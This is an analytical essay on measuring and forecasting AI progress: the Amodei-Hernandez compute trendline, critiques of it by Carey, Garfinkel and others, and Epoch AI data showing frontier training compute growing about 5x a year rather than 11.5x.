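Unpublished work in companies is a more serious omission, because it makes paper counts least informative about the organisations that build the most capable systems. Epoch AI identified 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which companies developed 87 without an academic partner and universities developed one. By contrast, universities produced 68.1% of the AI papers of 2024 whose authors' institutions are known, and industry produced 11.5%. Industry had 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 but only 6 in 2024, while its share of notable models grew. The 2024 figure could still change, but the decline is consistent with companies publishing less of their best research. Stanford HAI also found that several of the most expensive models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lacked published details such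 as the amount of training data.

AI tools that help people write papers are a newer problem, because they can raise the number of papers without any more research being done. If such tools let every researcher write 20% more papers, the total rises by 20%, which is more than two years of growth at the AI Index's average rate. The arXiv series of Krenn and colleagues ends in 2020, before chatbots that can draft a paper were widely available, but the AI Index series runs to 2024. Bibliographic records do not normally show how much of a paper a program wrote, so people compiling the counts cannot just subtract the effect. As the effect grows, the number of papers will become a less reliable guide to human effort.

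Researchers have also used the same records to study what the papers are about. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) argues that publication and citation counts describe the social organisation of AI research well but reveal little about how its topics change. It looks for patterns that appear before a topic suddenly becomes popular and uses them to forecast topics for 2026–2028.

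With a similar aim, Krenn and colleagues extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts in their sample and linked any two that appeared together. They then tested ten methods of predicting which unlinked pairs would appear together within one, three or five years. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a pair that later appears together above one that does not, so guessing scores 50%. The best methods scored up to 93%, and over 99.5% when predicting pairs that at least three papers would later combine.

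This is good evidence that bibliometric data can forecast what researchers will write about, but a popular combination of ideas may still fail to produce better systems. The concepts also vary in quality. In 2011 the best-connected one was "experimental result", a common phrase in papers rather than an AI method.

In CSET's *Measuring AI Development* (2021), Jack Clark, Kyle Miller and Rebecca Gelles suggested a way to connect publications with performance. They used CSET's Map of Science, a collection of citation clusters, to find out how fast research on a topic was growing and who was doing it. They then had people who knew the subject check whether benchmark scores had improved too. They applied this method to recognising the same person in different images, identifying speakers by their voices, and generating images.

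The combination can distinguish a subject that is only fashionable from one that is advancing, which paper and citation counts cannot do. But it needs experts for each topic, and it has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks, including saturation. CSET intended it as a way for governments to monitor AI continuously, and wrote that it was not an attempt to forecast developments.

### Research effort as an input

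Forecasters can also use paper counts to measure the inputs to AI research, regardless of how well the counts measure its results. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015), presented at a 2016 conference, proposed including research effort in a mathematical model of AI progress. Brundage thought most existing work was too static because it evaluated systems at one moment without explaining how the field had reached that point or how fast it might continue to progress.

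His model would treat hardware as one cause of progress. He distinguished several ways hardware and software interact. Faster chips let an existing algorithm perform better, and new software lets researchers use more chips at once. Better hardware or software can also make a program complete the same task faster. Faster chips also let researchers run more experiments, and so find better algorithms sooner.

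Brundage wanted the model to include two measures of human effort. The first was how much human help a system needs, because a program that plays many Atari games without adjustments for each one represents more progress than one that needs those adjustments to reach the same scores. The second was the scale and quality of the work that goes into inventing new algorithms. One possible unit for this work was the quality-adjusted research year, which gives more weight to a year of work by a more productive researcher. If eight researchers of ordinary productivity and two who are five times as productive work for a year, they supply 18 quality-adjusted years, compared with 10 years before the adjustment.

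Brundage suggested using bibliometrics and an analysis of funding to estimate research effort in each branch of AI. A forecaster could compare these estimates with past rates of progress in each branch and then extrapolate. This use of publication data is less demanding than measuring progress directly, because the data would only have to show how much work people had done. But if companies do a growing share of the work and publish less of it, a forecaster who relies on papers would underestimate recent effort and attribute its results to something else, such as hardware.

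In 2019, Gruetzemacher's *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* listed Brundage's paper among earlier studies of AI forecasting and described it as a framework for modelling AI progress. In 2020, he and his colleagues published a research agenda that cited work using publication data to compare institutions. They asked for more indicators of this kind that forecasters could use in statistical models.

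Counting researchers directly also has problems. The 2026 AI Index gives figures from Zeki, a company that identifies AI authors and inventors from their papers, datasets and models. Zeki found about 220,500 in the United States, 50,500 in India and 48,500 in Germany, but its data do not cover China, which publishes the most AI papers. Its counts also lack the adjustment for quality of work that Brundage wanted.

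Douglas and Verstyuk come closer to what Brundage had in mind. They argue that AI researchers' contribution is crucial and that forecasters can estimate it objectively. They use this contribution to explain why papers and patents have doubled only once for every five doublings of computing. If they are right, a forecast based on computing alone omits an important input that grows much more slowly than computing.

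## Why was the trendline judged the best indicator in 2019, and was that right?

Gruetzemacher gives very little argument for preferring the trendline. In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, he describes it in one paragraph of a literature review and mentions that critics had questioned whether the growth could last. He then lists four other efforts to plot or collect data on AI progress: the EFF notebook, AI Impacts' page on trends in algorithmic progress, Constantin's plots, and AI Metrics, Clark and Brundage's file of measurements. He concludes that the trendline "may be" the best indicator given his three requirements for a technology indicator, but he does not compare the five or explain how the trendline meets each requirement.

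Later in the paper he writes that the trendline met the criteria "relatively well", and that some metrics from research on AI benchmarks did too, so even in his own view the trendline's lead was narrow. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo had proposed those metrics, which measure how difficult a benchmark is, how well it separates strong systems from weak ones, and how able and how general each system is.

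Gruetzemacher also described the trendline inaccurately, calling the quantity "training costs" and then "training time", although Amodei and Hernandez had counted arithmetic operations. If training time had grown 300,000-fold from AlexNet's five and a half days, AlphaGo Zero would have taken about 4,500 years to train. Cost is closer to what they measured, but it rises more slowly than compute because each operation gets cheaper. A table in the same paper gives the doubling time as 18 months, which was OpenAI's original figure for Moore's law. The text gives 3.5 months, OpenAI's figure for the trendline at the time, so the figure in the table is probably a mistake. But anyone who extrapolated from it would have predicted 10-fold growth in five years instead of more than 100,000-fold.

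He preferred many indicators to a few and did not want forecasters to rely on the trendline alone, because he thought that reducing progress towards broadly capable systems to a handful of numbers ignores how uncertain the technology is. He thought the existing work on benchmark metrics was probably enough for now, and wanted researchers to look for more indicators like the trendline. In his framework, forecasters show experts an extrapolated trend and ask whether it is reasonable. The experts can then adjust it, so an indicator can be useful without being a reliable forecast by itself.

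### The five efforts against the three requirements

The table compares the five efforts as they stood in mid-2019, when Gruetzemacher's paper appeared. It groups three of them because the EFF notebook drew on Constantin's plots and the AI Metrics data.

| Effort | Measures how well the technology works | Covers older technology | Historical data | One unit for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei-Hernandez trendline | No, measures an input | No, only neural networks since 2012 | 15 systems over five years | Yes |
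| EFF notebook, Constantin's plots, AI Metrics data | Yes, task by task | Yes, for tasks such as chess and ImageNet | Many results, but large gaps, and no updates to the notebook after 2017 | No |
| AI Impacts' page on algorithms | Yes, in most of its six domains | Yes | Decades for chess, Go and factoring, but ends in 2013 | No |

On the three requirements alone, the trendline does worst. It does not measure how well anything works. It also covered no older technology, and it could not have included expert systems, which have no training compute to plot. The notebook, by contrast, has ImageNet results from 2010 and 2011, before neural networks became dominant, on the same scale as the later ones.

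The trendline's historical record was also short. OpenAI extended it back to 1959 only in a November 2019 addendum, some months after Gruetzemacher's paper. But he required that enough data exist to *compute* historical values, and the addendum showed that there was enough.

The trendline's advantage is in the last column, which is not one of the three requirements. Gruetzemacher wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning any set of AI technologies that could dramatically reshape society, and no single benchmark measures progress towards that. Chess ratings, for example, meet all three requirements but measure progress only in chess. Of the efforts he named, only the trendline put very different AI systems on a single curve.

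His judgement is therefore defensible if one also requires breadth and accepts compute as a stand-in for capability. Forecasters often use stand-ins. Moore's law, for instance, describes the number of transistors on a chip rather than how fast the chip runs programs. But compute is only useful as a stand-in if its relation to capability is reasonably stable.

### Does more compute mean better performance?

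A year later, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) tested that relation systematically. It examined 1,058 research papers on five tasks: classifying images, detecting objects in images, answering questions about a text, recognising names in a text, and translating English into French. For each task, it compared the performance of published models with the compute used to produce them.

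They began with a theoretical estimate. Neural networks often work best with more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow along with the number of examples, n. The cost of training depends on the product of the two, so it grows at least as fast as n². Statistical theory also indicates that error falls at best in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples and 16 times as much compute. If performance is the inverse of the error rate, then:

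compute ∝ performance^4

Real models needed far more compute. On ImageNet the fitted exponent was 9, so halving the error rate took about 2^9, or 512, times as much compute. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent was 7 to 13.9, which corresponds to a range of 128 to about 15,000 times.

That estimate uses the number of arithmetic operations in a single pass through the network, which few papers on the other tasks reported. To compare tasks, Thompson and colleagues estimated compute from the hardware and training time. This is Amodei and Hernandez's GPU-time method without the adjustment for utilization. The last two columns of the table show what the fitted exponents imply.

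| Task | Exponent | Compute needed to double performance | Time needed if compute doubles every 3.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 7.7 | about 210x | 2.2 years |
| Image classification | about 14 | about 16,000x | 4 years |
| Object detection, name recognition, translation into French | about 50 | about 10^15x | 14 years |

Performance rose with compute on all five tasks, and the relation was statistically strong. This supports Gruetzemacher's use of compute as an indicator. But the table also shows that the same growth in compute would double performance in about two years on one task and fourteen on another, so a forecaster cannot convert the trendline into a single rate of progress.

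Compute also left much of the variation unexplained. It explained 43% of the variance in ImageNet performance in the main analysis, and 29% to 68% across the five tasks using the hardware-based measure. The researchers had to exclude many papers that lacked compute details. They found no clear relation between compute and performance for English-to-German translation, because the models differed too little in compute.

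Later papers tend to use more compute, so better methods could have caused some of the apparent effect of compute. To check this, the researchers added a time trend to their ImageNet analysis. The dependence on compute remained as strong, and the time trend explained a further 12% of the variance. Three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, or about 2.2x a year, which is well within the range of efficiency estimates for that period.

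The shape of the relation between compute and performance is also uncertain. A power law, as in the formula above, fitted best overall, but the researchers thought it plausible that compute requirements grow exponentially with performance. This matters for forecasting because two curves that fit the same data about equally well can diverge rapidly beyond it.

Thompson and colleagues argue that deep learning needs so much computation because it is flexible. In their simulation, only 10 of 1,000 possible factors affect the outcome. To reach the same accuracy, a model that used only those 10 factors needed 15 observations, while a flexible model that considered all 1,000 needed 1,500. Penalizing the flexible model for using many factors reduced this to 175, but saved much less computation than data.

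In the simulation, knowing which factors matter takes the place of data and computation. The same is true of AI systems that rely on human expertise, so comparing their compute with a neural network's would help little in judging which works better. This is another reason compute does poorly on the requirement to cover older technology.

### Garfinkel's argument about low returns

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Ben Garfinkel had already pointed out that the rapid growth in compute could mean very capable systems would arrive later than expected, not sooner, as many people had concluded. If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had also overestimated how much progress each increase in compute produced.

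Compute for AI grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, or about 18 doublings. Growth at the rate of Moore's law would have been only 7-fold, or 2.8 doublings. Someone who assumed that slower rate would have thought each doubling produced more than six times as much progress as it did.

Garfinkel added that people had overestimated how long the growth could continue. If compute was one of the main causes of progress, he expected progress to slow fairly soon, and AI systems to still be underwhelming at that point. He noted that in other fields, rapidly rising inputs are usually a cause for pessimism. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research spending has grown exponentially while they develop new drugs at only a steady pace.

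The high exponents in Thompson and colleagues' study fit his argument about returns, at least for benchmark scores. But small gains on a benchmark can matter a lot in practice. A translation program may become useful only once its error rate falls below some threshold, so the small improvement that crosses it could be worth more than all the earlier ones.

Garfinkel acknowledged one way to defend the more optimistic reading. A forecaster would have to estimate how much compute a system needs to match the human brain, then show that this much will be available before growth in compute runs out and that having it would be nearly enough to build such a system. He thought it would be very difficult to make all three steps convincing. Even if someone did, he thought the trendline would mainly change the forecast date, for example from ten years away to five.

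*On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies to him along these lines by comparing an AI system's compute with that of a human brain. If human-level performance takes roughly a brain's worth of compute, the date when that much becomes available matters more than the returns so far.

Nobody knows how much compute is equivalent to a human brain, so comparing the trend with the brain cannot produce a useful date. Carey used estimates that AI Impacts had collected to calculate the compute needed to simulate a brain for the eighteen years of childhood. The median estimate gave about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would have reached in about three and a half years. But the lowest gave only 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, and the highest gave 7 × 10^13.

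The disagreement depends on whether anyone can measure how far AI is from human-level ability. If forecasters had a reliable scale of capability, they could extrapolate progress on it directly, and Garfinkel's point about low returns would be much stronger. Without one, it is tempting to use the brain as a reference point because compute can at least be measured in a standard unit.

Finally, Garfinkel argues that the trendline reveals relatively little about future progress if that progress depends more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher than on the best-funded projects.

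### How long could the growth last?

Gruetzemacher considered the economic objection the most compelling. Carey had made it in detail in July 2018, using the 3.5-month doubling time that OpenAI then gave. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in 0.97 years. The price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest project rose nearly as fast as its compute. The time it takes for the cost to rise tenfold is:

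years per tenfold rise in cost = 1 / (1/0.97 − 1/P)

where P is the number of years in which prices fall tenfold. Carey's published answer is 1.1 to 1.4 years. The correct result is slightly lower, about 1.05 to 1.3 years, because he subtracted 1/P from 0.97 instead of from 1/0.97. The slip makes little difference because 0.97 is so close to 1.

Carey then estimated the starting cost. Training AlphaGo Zero would have cost about $35 million at the prices Google charged the public for its TPU chips. He guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that, and used a round figure of $10 million for the whole project, including preliminary experiments.

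Carey assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one project, about as much as Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. The US government might spend up to $200 billion, or 1% of gross domestic product (GDP), roughly the share it spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Going from $10 million to $20 billion is a 2,000-fold increase, or 3.3 tenfold steps, which would take about 3.5 to 4.5 years by Carey's figures.

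Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser wrote in *AI and Compute* (2022), a CSET report with the same title as OpenAI's post, that the supply of chips would prevent growth at the trendline's rate from continuing for long. They calculated that by the end of 2025, a single model on the trendline would need every GPU in every data centre for about three years, the conventional lifetime of an AI chip.

| What would have to happen | Calculation by | Date the trend reaches this point |
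|---|---|---|
| A company spends $20 billion on one project | Carey | 2022 to early 2023 |
| A government spends $200 billion on one project | Carey | 2023 to 2024 |
| A government spends $200 billion, and new hardware makes compute another 1,000 times cheaper | Carey | 2026 to 2028 |
| One model uses every data-centre GPU for three years | Lohn and Musser | end of 2025 |

Carey's dates count from July 2018 and use his published figures. He stressed that his results were upper bounds, and that growth could stop sooner if AI research proved less profitable than expected. For the trend to continue for long, the economy would have to grow about tenfold every year.

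The dates depend on guesses about what companies and governments would be willing to spend, but errors in these guesses change them little. By Carey's figures, if a company could spend $200 billion instead of $20 billion, the trend would last only 1.1 to 1.4 years longer. Similarly, doubling the world's supply of GPUs would delay Lohn and Musser's limit by only 3.4 months.

CSET warned that the slowdown in compute growth "may have already begun". One of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, but only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had used three years earlier.

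### What did AI experts expect?

Gruetzemacher responded to the economic objection by citing a survey in which AI experts expected the trend to continue for at least ten years. He and two colleagues had conducted the survey in the summer of 2018 (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019, *Forecasting Transformative AI*). They approached randomly selected attendees at three AI conferences in Stockholm and Prague, collected 406 email addresses and received 203 responses, of which 164 were complete.

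Near the end of the questionnaire, participants saw OpenAI's plot and were asked how likely the trend was to continue for five years and for ten. In the combined answers, the median probability that it would last ten years was over 75%.

This is hard to reconcile with Carey's arithmetic. Ten more years of doubling every 3.5 months would multiply compute by about 20 billion. Even if the price of compute fell tenfold every four years, the largest project in 2028 would cost over $600 trillion, more than 30 times US GDP when Carey wrote. If new hardware made compute another thousand times cheaper, the project would still cost over $600 billion.

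The experts may have understood the question loosely, as asking whether compute would keep growing exponentially at some rapid rate, which would be a much more reasonable prediction. They may also have extended the line on the plot without considering the cost, since the question, as the paper describes it, gave them no reason to think about it. Being an expert in AI also does not make someone good at forecasting. Of the 157 participants the researchers counted as experts, 41 gave a probability of 0% or 100% for at least one of four uncertain events in the next few years.

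The survey shows that many researchers took the trend seriously, but it does not resolve the economic objection. Assuming a doubling time of exactly 3.4 months, a forecaster in mid-2019 had good reason to extrapolate the trend for about three years at most, unless governments intervened or computation became much cheaper.

Another question in the survey is more relevant to whether compute can stand in for capability. When asked how much faster AI would progress if everyone in the field had unlimited compute, 51.2% of respondents said the rate would at least double, so most evidently thought that a lack of compute was holding research back. But the question concerned compute for all researchers, whereas the trendline shows only the largest training runs.

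### The 2020 Delphi study

A year after his paper, Gruetzemacher and four co-authors asked other forecasters what the field should study, including which indicators to use. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer individually, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. They invited 32 experts in economics, forecasting and related fields. Fifteen replied, and 12 of them completed the second round.

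In the first round, the experts listed the questions and methods they thought researchers should prioritise. In the second, they rated each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The table gives the average scores for the questions most relevant to choosing an indicator.

| Research question | Importance | Feasibility | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which performance metrics are relevant and most effective? | 4.26 | 3.54 | 7 |
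| How can we assess the quality of a benchmark's signal? | 4.20 | 3.44 | 9 |
| What are the most useful indicators, such as compute, talent, investment or benchmark performance? | 4.10 | 3.89 | 8 |
| How do we best evaluate overall AI progress? | 3.93 | 3.00 | 11 |
| Are existing benchmarks relevant or useful? | 3.87 | 3.78 | 9 |
| Average of all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 | – |

The experts rated research questions, not the indicators themselves, so the study cannot show whether they preferred compute to benchmarks. It does show that they considered the choice of indicator an open and important problem. The order of the questions means little with so few ratings. The score for the question about the most useful indicators has a standard error of about 0.3 and differs from every other score in the table by less than that.

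They also favoured extrapolation as a method. It scored 4.07 for importance and 4.4 for feasibility, both well above average, though only six people rated it. They gave their highest importance score, 4.62, to the question of how to validate forecasts of AI progress.

In the resulting research agenda, Gruetzemacher and his co-authors wrote that the hard part of extrapolation is finding an indicator that has enough data and also signals something important to decision-makers. Their example was a language model's prediction error, which, like perplexity, does not indicate which tasks the next model will be able to do.

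## Does the trend survive in larger compute datasets?

Amodei and Hernandez fitted their line to 15 systems, all from before 2018. Researchers have since estimated the training compute of well over a thousand models. In these larger datasets, compute grew at close to the line's rate of one doubling every 3.4 months during the years OpenAI studied. It then grew more slowly, and by 2025 the largest known training run was tens of thousands of times smaller than the 2018 line implies.

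### 123 milestone systems

Sevilla and colleagues compiled the first dataset much larger than Amodei and Hernandez's in 2022. It contains 123 machine learning systems from 1952 to early 2022, taken from literature reviews, highly cited conference papers, Papers With Code and earlier collections. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of notability, such as having over 1,000 citations, historical importance or a prominent practical use. The researchers used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, because these had had little time to attract citations.

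Unlike OpenAI, they did not require a system to have used a lot of compute for its time. The Transformer, which OpenAI left off its chart, easily qualifies under their rules. They did remove a few systems that had used exceptionally little compute, meaning that the logarithm of their compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for systems from about the same time. Many of the removed systems came from unusual fields, such as programs that play poker or hide and seek.

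Where a paper did not report its training compute, they used OpenAI's two estimation methods and counted only the final training run. They expected most of their estimates to be correct within a factor of about 2. They divided the history of training compute into three eras:

| Era | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17–29 months |
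| Deep learning, 2010–2022, without the largest systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| Large-scale systems, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17 months |

The first row agrees well with OpenAI's 2019 addendum, which found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. The second row confirms that growth then became much faster, but its doubling time of 5.7 months means growth of 4.3x a year, compared with 11.5x for the Amodei-Hernandez trendline.

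Sevilla and colleagues date the change to about 2010, two years before AlexNet, which Hernandez had credited with the kink in the graph. They point out that researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs since at least 2006, and that speech recognition specialists were turning to deep learning between 2009 and 2012. They found no sudden jump in compute in either 2010 or 2012. The doubling time is nearly the same either way, at 5.6 months if the era starts in 2010 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2012.

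### Why the whole period grows more slowly than either part

To find out why their rate differed from OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues split their data at AlphaZero, one of the last systems on OpenAI's chart.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to AlphaZero, September 2012–December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8–6.2 months |
| After AlphaZero, December 2017–February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3–7.1 months |
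| Whole period, September 2012–February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9–6.8 months |

For the years OpenAI analyzed, the larger sample gives nearly the same doubling time as the original 15 systems. In the last row, compute seems to grow more slowly over the whole period than in either part of it. This can happen because the lines for the two parts do not meet. The first line reaches about 10^21 FLOP at the end of 2017, while the second starts twenty times lower, at about 5 × 10^19.

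The first line rises by about 16.6 doublings and the second by about 11. The drop between them cancels 4.3 doublings, which leaves about 23.3 over 113 months, or one doubling every 4.9 months. The rest of the difference arises because the line for the whole period is fitted to all 93 systems and does not have to pass through the ends of the other two. It starts eight times higher than the first line and ends slightly lower than the second.

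Much of the drop comes from a few systems that used exceptional amounts of compute. The earlier period has seven of these among its 31 systems, and all seven appeared in its last 27 months, so they pull up the end of the trendline. In the later period they are more evenly spread. But some of the drop remains when these very large systems are excluded. Among the other systems, compute doubles every 4.5 months before AlphaZero and every 4.2 months after it, but only every 5.7 months when a single line is fitted to both groups.

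The differences between these rates could also be partly due to chance. The interval for the first period, 2.8 to 6.2 months, includes the 5.7 months found for the full period. Even with twice as many systems as OpenAI had, five years of data were not enough to distinguish a doubling time of 3.4 months from one of 5.7 months. Over five years, compute would grow about 205,000-fold at the first rate and about 1,500-fold at the second.

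### One trend that slowed, or two trends?

Sevilla and colleagues offer two readings of their data. In the first, a single trend slowed after 2017. In the second, a group of very large systems separated from the rest in late 2015, beginning with an early version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, while the remaining systems continued at the old rate. On the second reading, OpenAI's line was so steep because it mixed the two groups just as the very large systems were emerging.

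| Group | Until AlphaZero | After AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Regular-scale systems | 4.5 months (24 systems) | 4.2 months (47 systems) |
| Large-scale systems | 3.0 months (7 systems, from September 2015) | 8.7 months (15 systems) |

They prefer the second reading because it fits the years after 2017 better and because companies had begun to spend far more on a few prominent projects than one would expect from earlier trends. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

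But they had first picked the large-scale systems by eye, and only then found a Z-score threshold that reproduced their choice. When they tried lower thresholds, the group's doubling time for 2016–2022 rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. They were still not confident that the two groups were distinct.

The slowdown also appears under the second reading, but only among the largest systems, whose doubling time rose from 3.0 to 8.7 months, with 95% intervals that do not overlap. These are the systems that the Amodei-Hernandez trendline was meant to track. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including the 2020–2022 chip shortage, limited budgets, the difficulty of building and running huge computing clusters, and large models that companies never disclosed.

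Others had already noticed a slowdown among the largest systems. Alex Lyzhov (2021) added recent large experiments to OpenAI's chart in an online post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. He found that the compute of the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. He concluded that the trend had ended around when OpenAI published it.

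The largest experiment Lyzhov knew of was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He estimated that a model would need about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 to be on the trendline in 2021, at a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion. His estimate probably understates the gap, because a line that starts at AlphaGo Zero and doubles every 3.4 months reaches more than 2,000 times GPT-3's compute by the spring of 2021.

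Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to $12 million, so growth slowed long before any company approached the $20 billion limit that Carey assumed.

### The Go programs near the end of the line

AlphaGo Zero strongly influences OpenAI's line because it is one of the largest systems and one of the last. A best-fit line through the 11 systems whose compute OpenAI calculates in its appendix gives a doubling time of about 3.7 months. Adding AlphaGo Zero, at Carey's estimate of 1,860 petaflop/s-days, shortens this to about 3.3 months and raises the implied growth over five years from about 80,000-fold to about 300,000-fold.

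The larger datasets also include AlphaGo Master, a closely related program from 2017 that is not on OpenAI's chart. The two programs used so much compute that they steepen a trendline that ends with them and flatten one that begins with them. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, an analysis of data up to May 2024, concludes that they "single-handedly warp the trend". After the beginning of 2018, the compute of the largest models grew 3.3x a year with both programs included and 4.2x a year without them.

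There is a reasonable case for leaving them out. Both learned by playing games, and Epoch AI notes that most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data. Sevilla and colleagues also found no consistent trend among game-playing systems. They estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, but the interval was wide enough to include falling compute. Growth was much steadier in vision and language, with doubling times of 6.0 and 4.8 months.

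The trend is smoother if a forecaster removes the two largest systems of 2017 after seeing that later models did not keep up with them. But nobody could have known in 2018 that these two were exceptions. Amodei and Hernandez had no later systems to compare them with, and AlphaGo Zero fitted the steep line through the earlier systems quite well.

AlphaGo Zero's compute is uncertain. Epoch AI puts it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP in a list of notable models that runs to September 2025. Carey's estimate is 1.6 × 10^23, about 250 times higher. The two figures may count different things. For example, leaving out the simulated games would lower the total considerably.

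If the lower figure is right and comparable with the others, compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero rather than 300,000-fold, which would be a doubling every 5.9 months. OpenAI's chart would still contain one steep rise, because Google's Neural Machine Translation system used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, a doubling every 3.5 months. But that estimate depends on OpenAI's guess about how much more compute the commercial version needed than the published one. So two of the high points behind the 3.4-month figure are very uncertain.

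### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI has continued to expand the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues started. Its staff follow publications, press releases and news reports, and an automated search looks for new models every week. According to its documentation, the database contained 3,731 models by November 2026, but only 1,429 of them (38%) had a figure for training compute and could be used to estimate a compute trend.

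A forecaster can choose among several subsets:

- Notable models, of which there are 1,128. Epoch AI's *AI Models* counts a model as notable if it improved the state of the art on a recognised benchmark, has over 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically important or cost more than $1 million to develop.
- Frontier models, of which there are 138. These were among the largest by training compute when their developers released them. Some of Epoch AI's pages define the frontier as the top ten models and others as the top five.
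- Large-scale models, which used more than 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI lists 521 that did or may have done so. Unlike the frontier, this threshold does not rise over time.

Defining a frontier model as one in the top ten removes some of the judgement involved in earlier datasets. Epoch AI also tried every group size from one model to twenty and found similar growth rates.

Each record has a confidence grade. Epoch AI expects "Confident" figures to be correct within a factor of 3, "Likely" figures within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" figures within a factor of 30. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades have represented 90% confidence intervals since June 2024.

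Errors of this size can matter over short periods. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, estimated compute doubled every 5.8 months. If the estimate for Grok 4 were wrong by a factor of 3, the doubling time could be as short as 5.0 months or as long as 6.8 months. If it were wrong by a factor of 30, the range would be 3.9 to 10.7 months. Fitting a line to many models reduces the effect of individual errors, but not of an error that affects all recent models in the same way.

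The table compares rates from different subsets. All but the first and last rows come from the 2024 analysis.

| Series | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei-Hernandez trendline | 2012–2017 | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| All notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models (top ten) | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models without the two Go programs | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
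| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5x | 3.7 months |
| Largest language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0x | 5.2 months |
| Frontier language models, latest estimate | since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

The latest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page updated in November 2026. An Epoch AI summary from September 2026 gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x a year, or a doubling time of 4.6 to 6.0 months. The trendline's 11.5x a year is far above this range.

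Epoch AI's figures on spending and chips are also consistent with the 5x rate. Training costs are rising about 3.5x a year, and performance per dollar has risen about 1.49x a year since 2023, which multiply to compute growth of about 5.2x a year. Most of the growth in compute therefore still comes from higher spending, as it did when Amodei and Hernandez drew their chart.

The rate for notable language models, 9.5x a year, is nearly as high as OpenAI's. Epoch AI attributes this to language models catching up with the largest systems in other fields. They were comparatively small in 2017, so developers could enlarge them quickly until they reached the frontier in about 2020. Growth then fell to about 5x a year.

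A similar process may explain the original trendline. Epoch AI suggests that before 2018, most machine learning experiments were small compared with the computing power available. Once researchers saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up rapidly by using more of the existing chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed better hardware and large purpose-built clusters, which took longer to obtain. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits Hernandez's 2020 remark about existing chips. If it is correct, the 3.4-month doubling time reflected a one-time adjustment that had to end.

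### From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4

Extending the trendline shows how much the difference in growth rates matters. AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, and Grok 4 about 92.7 months later. At one doubling every 3.4 months:

1.6 × 10^23 × 2^(92.7/3.4) ≈ 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4. The trendline's projection is about 52,000 times as large. The next table makes the same comparison for earlier models and adds a forecast that starts from GPT-3 and grows 4x to 5x a year.

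| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | 3.4-month doublings from AlphaGo Zero | Overshoot | 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^25 | about 310x | starting point |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^28 | about 4,300x | 1.5–2.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^31 | about 52,000x | 3.7–12 × 10^26 |

No developer could have trained a model that matched the trendline in 2025. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the data centre would need about 550 years at full speed to complete the 2.6 × 10^31 operations that the trendline projects for 2025.

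The size of the forecast's error depends on the starting point. From Epoch AI's lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, the same growth rate gives about 10^29 FLOP by July 2025, which is still about 210 times too high. A calculation that leaves out AlphaGo Zero gives a more moderate rate of 5.1x a year, based on a roughly billionfold rise in compute from AlexNet to Grok 4 in just under 13 years.

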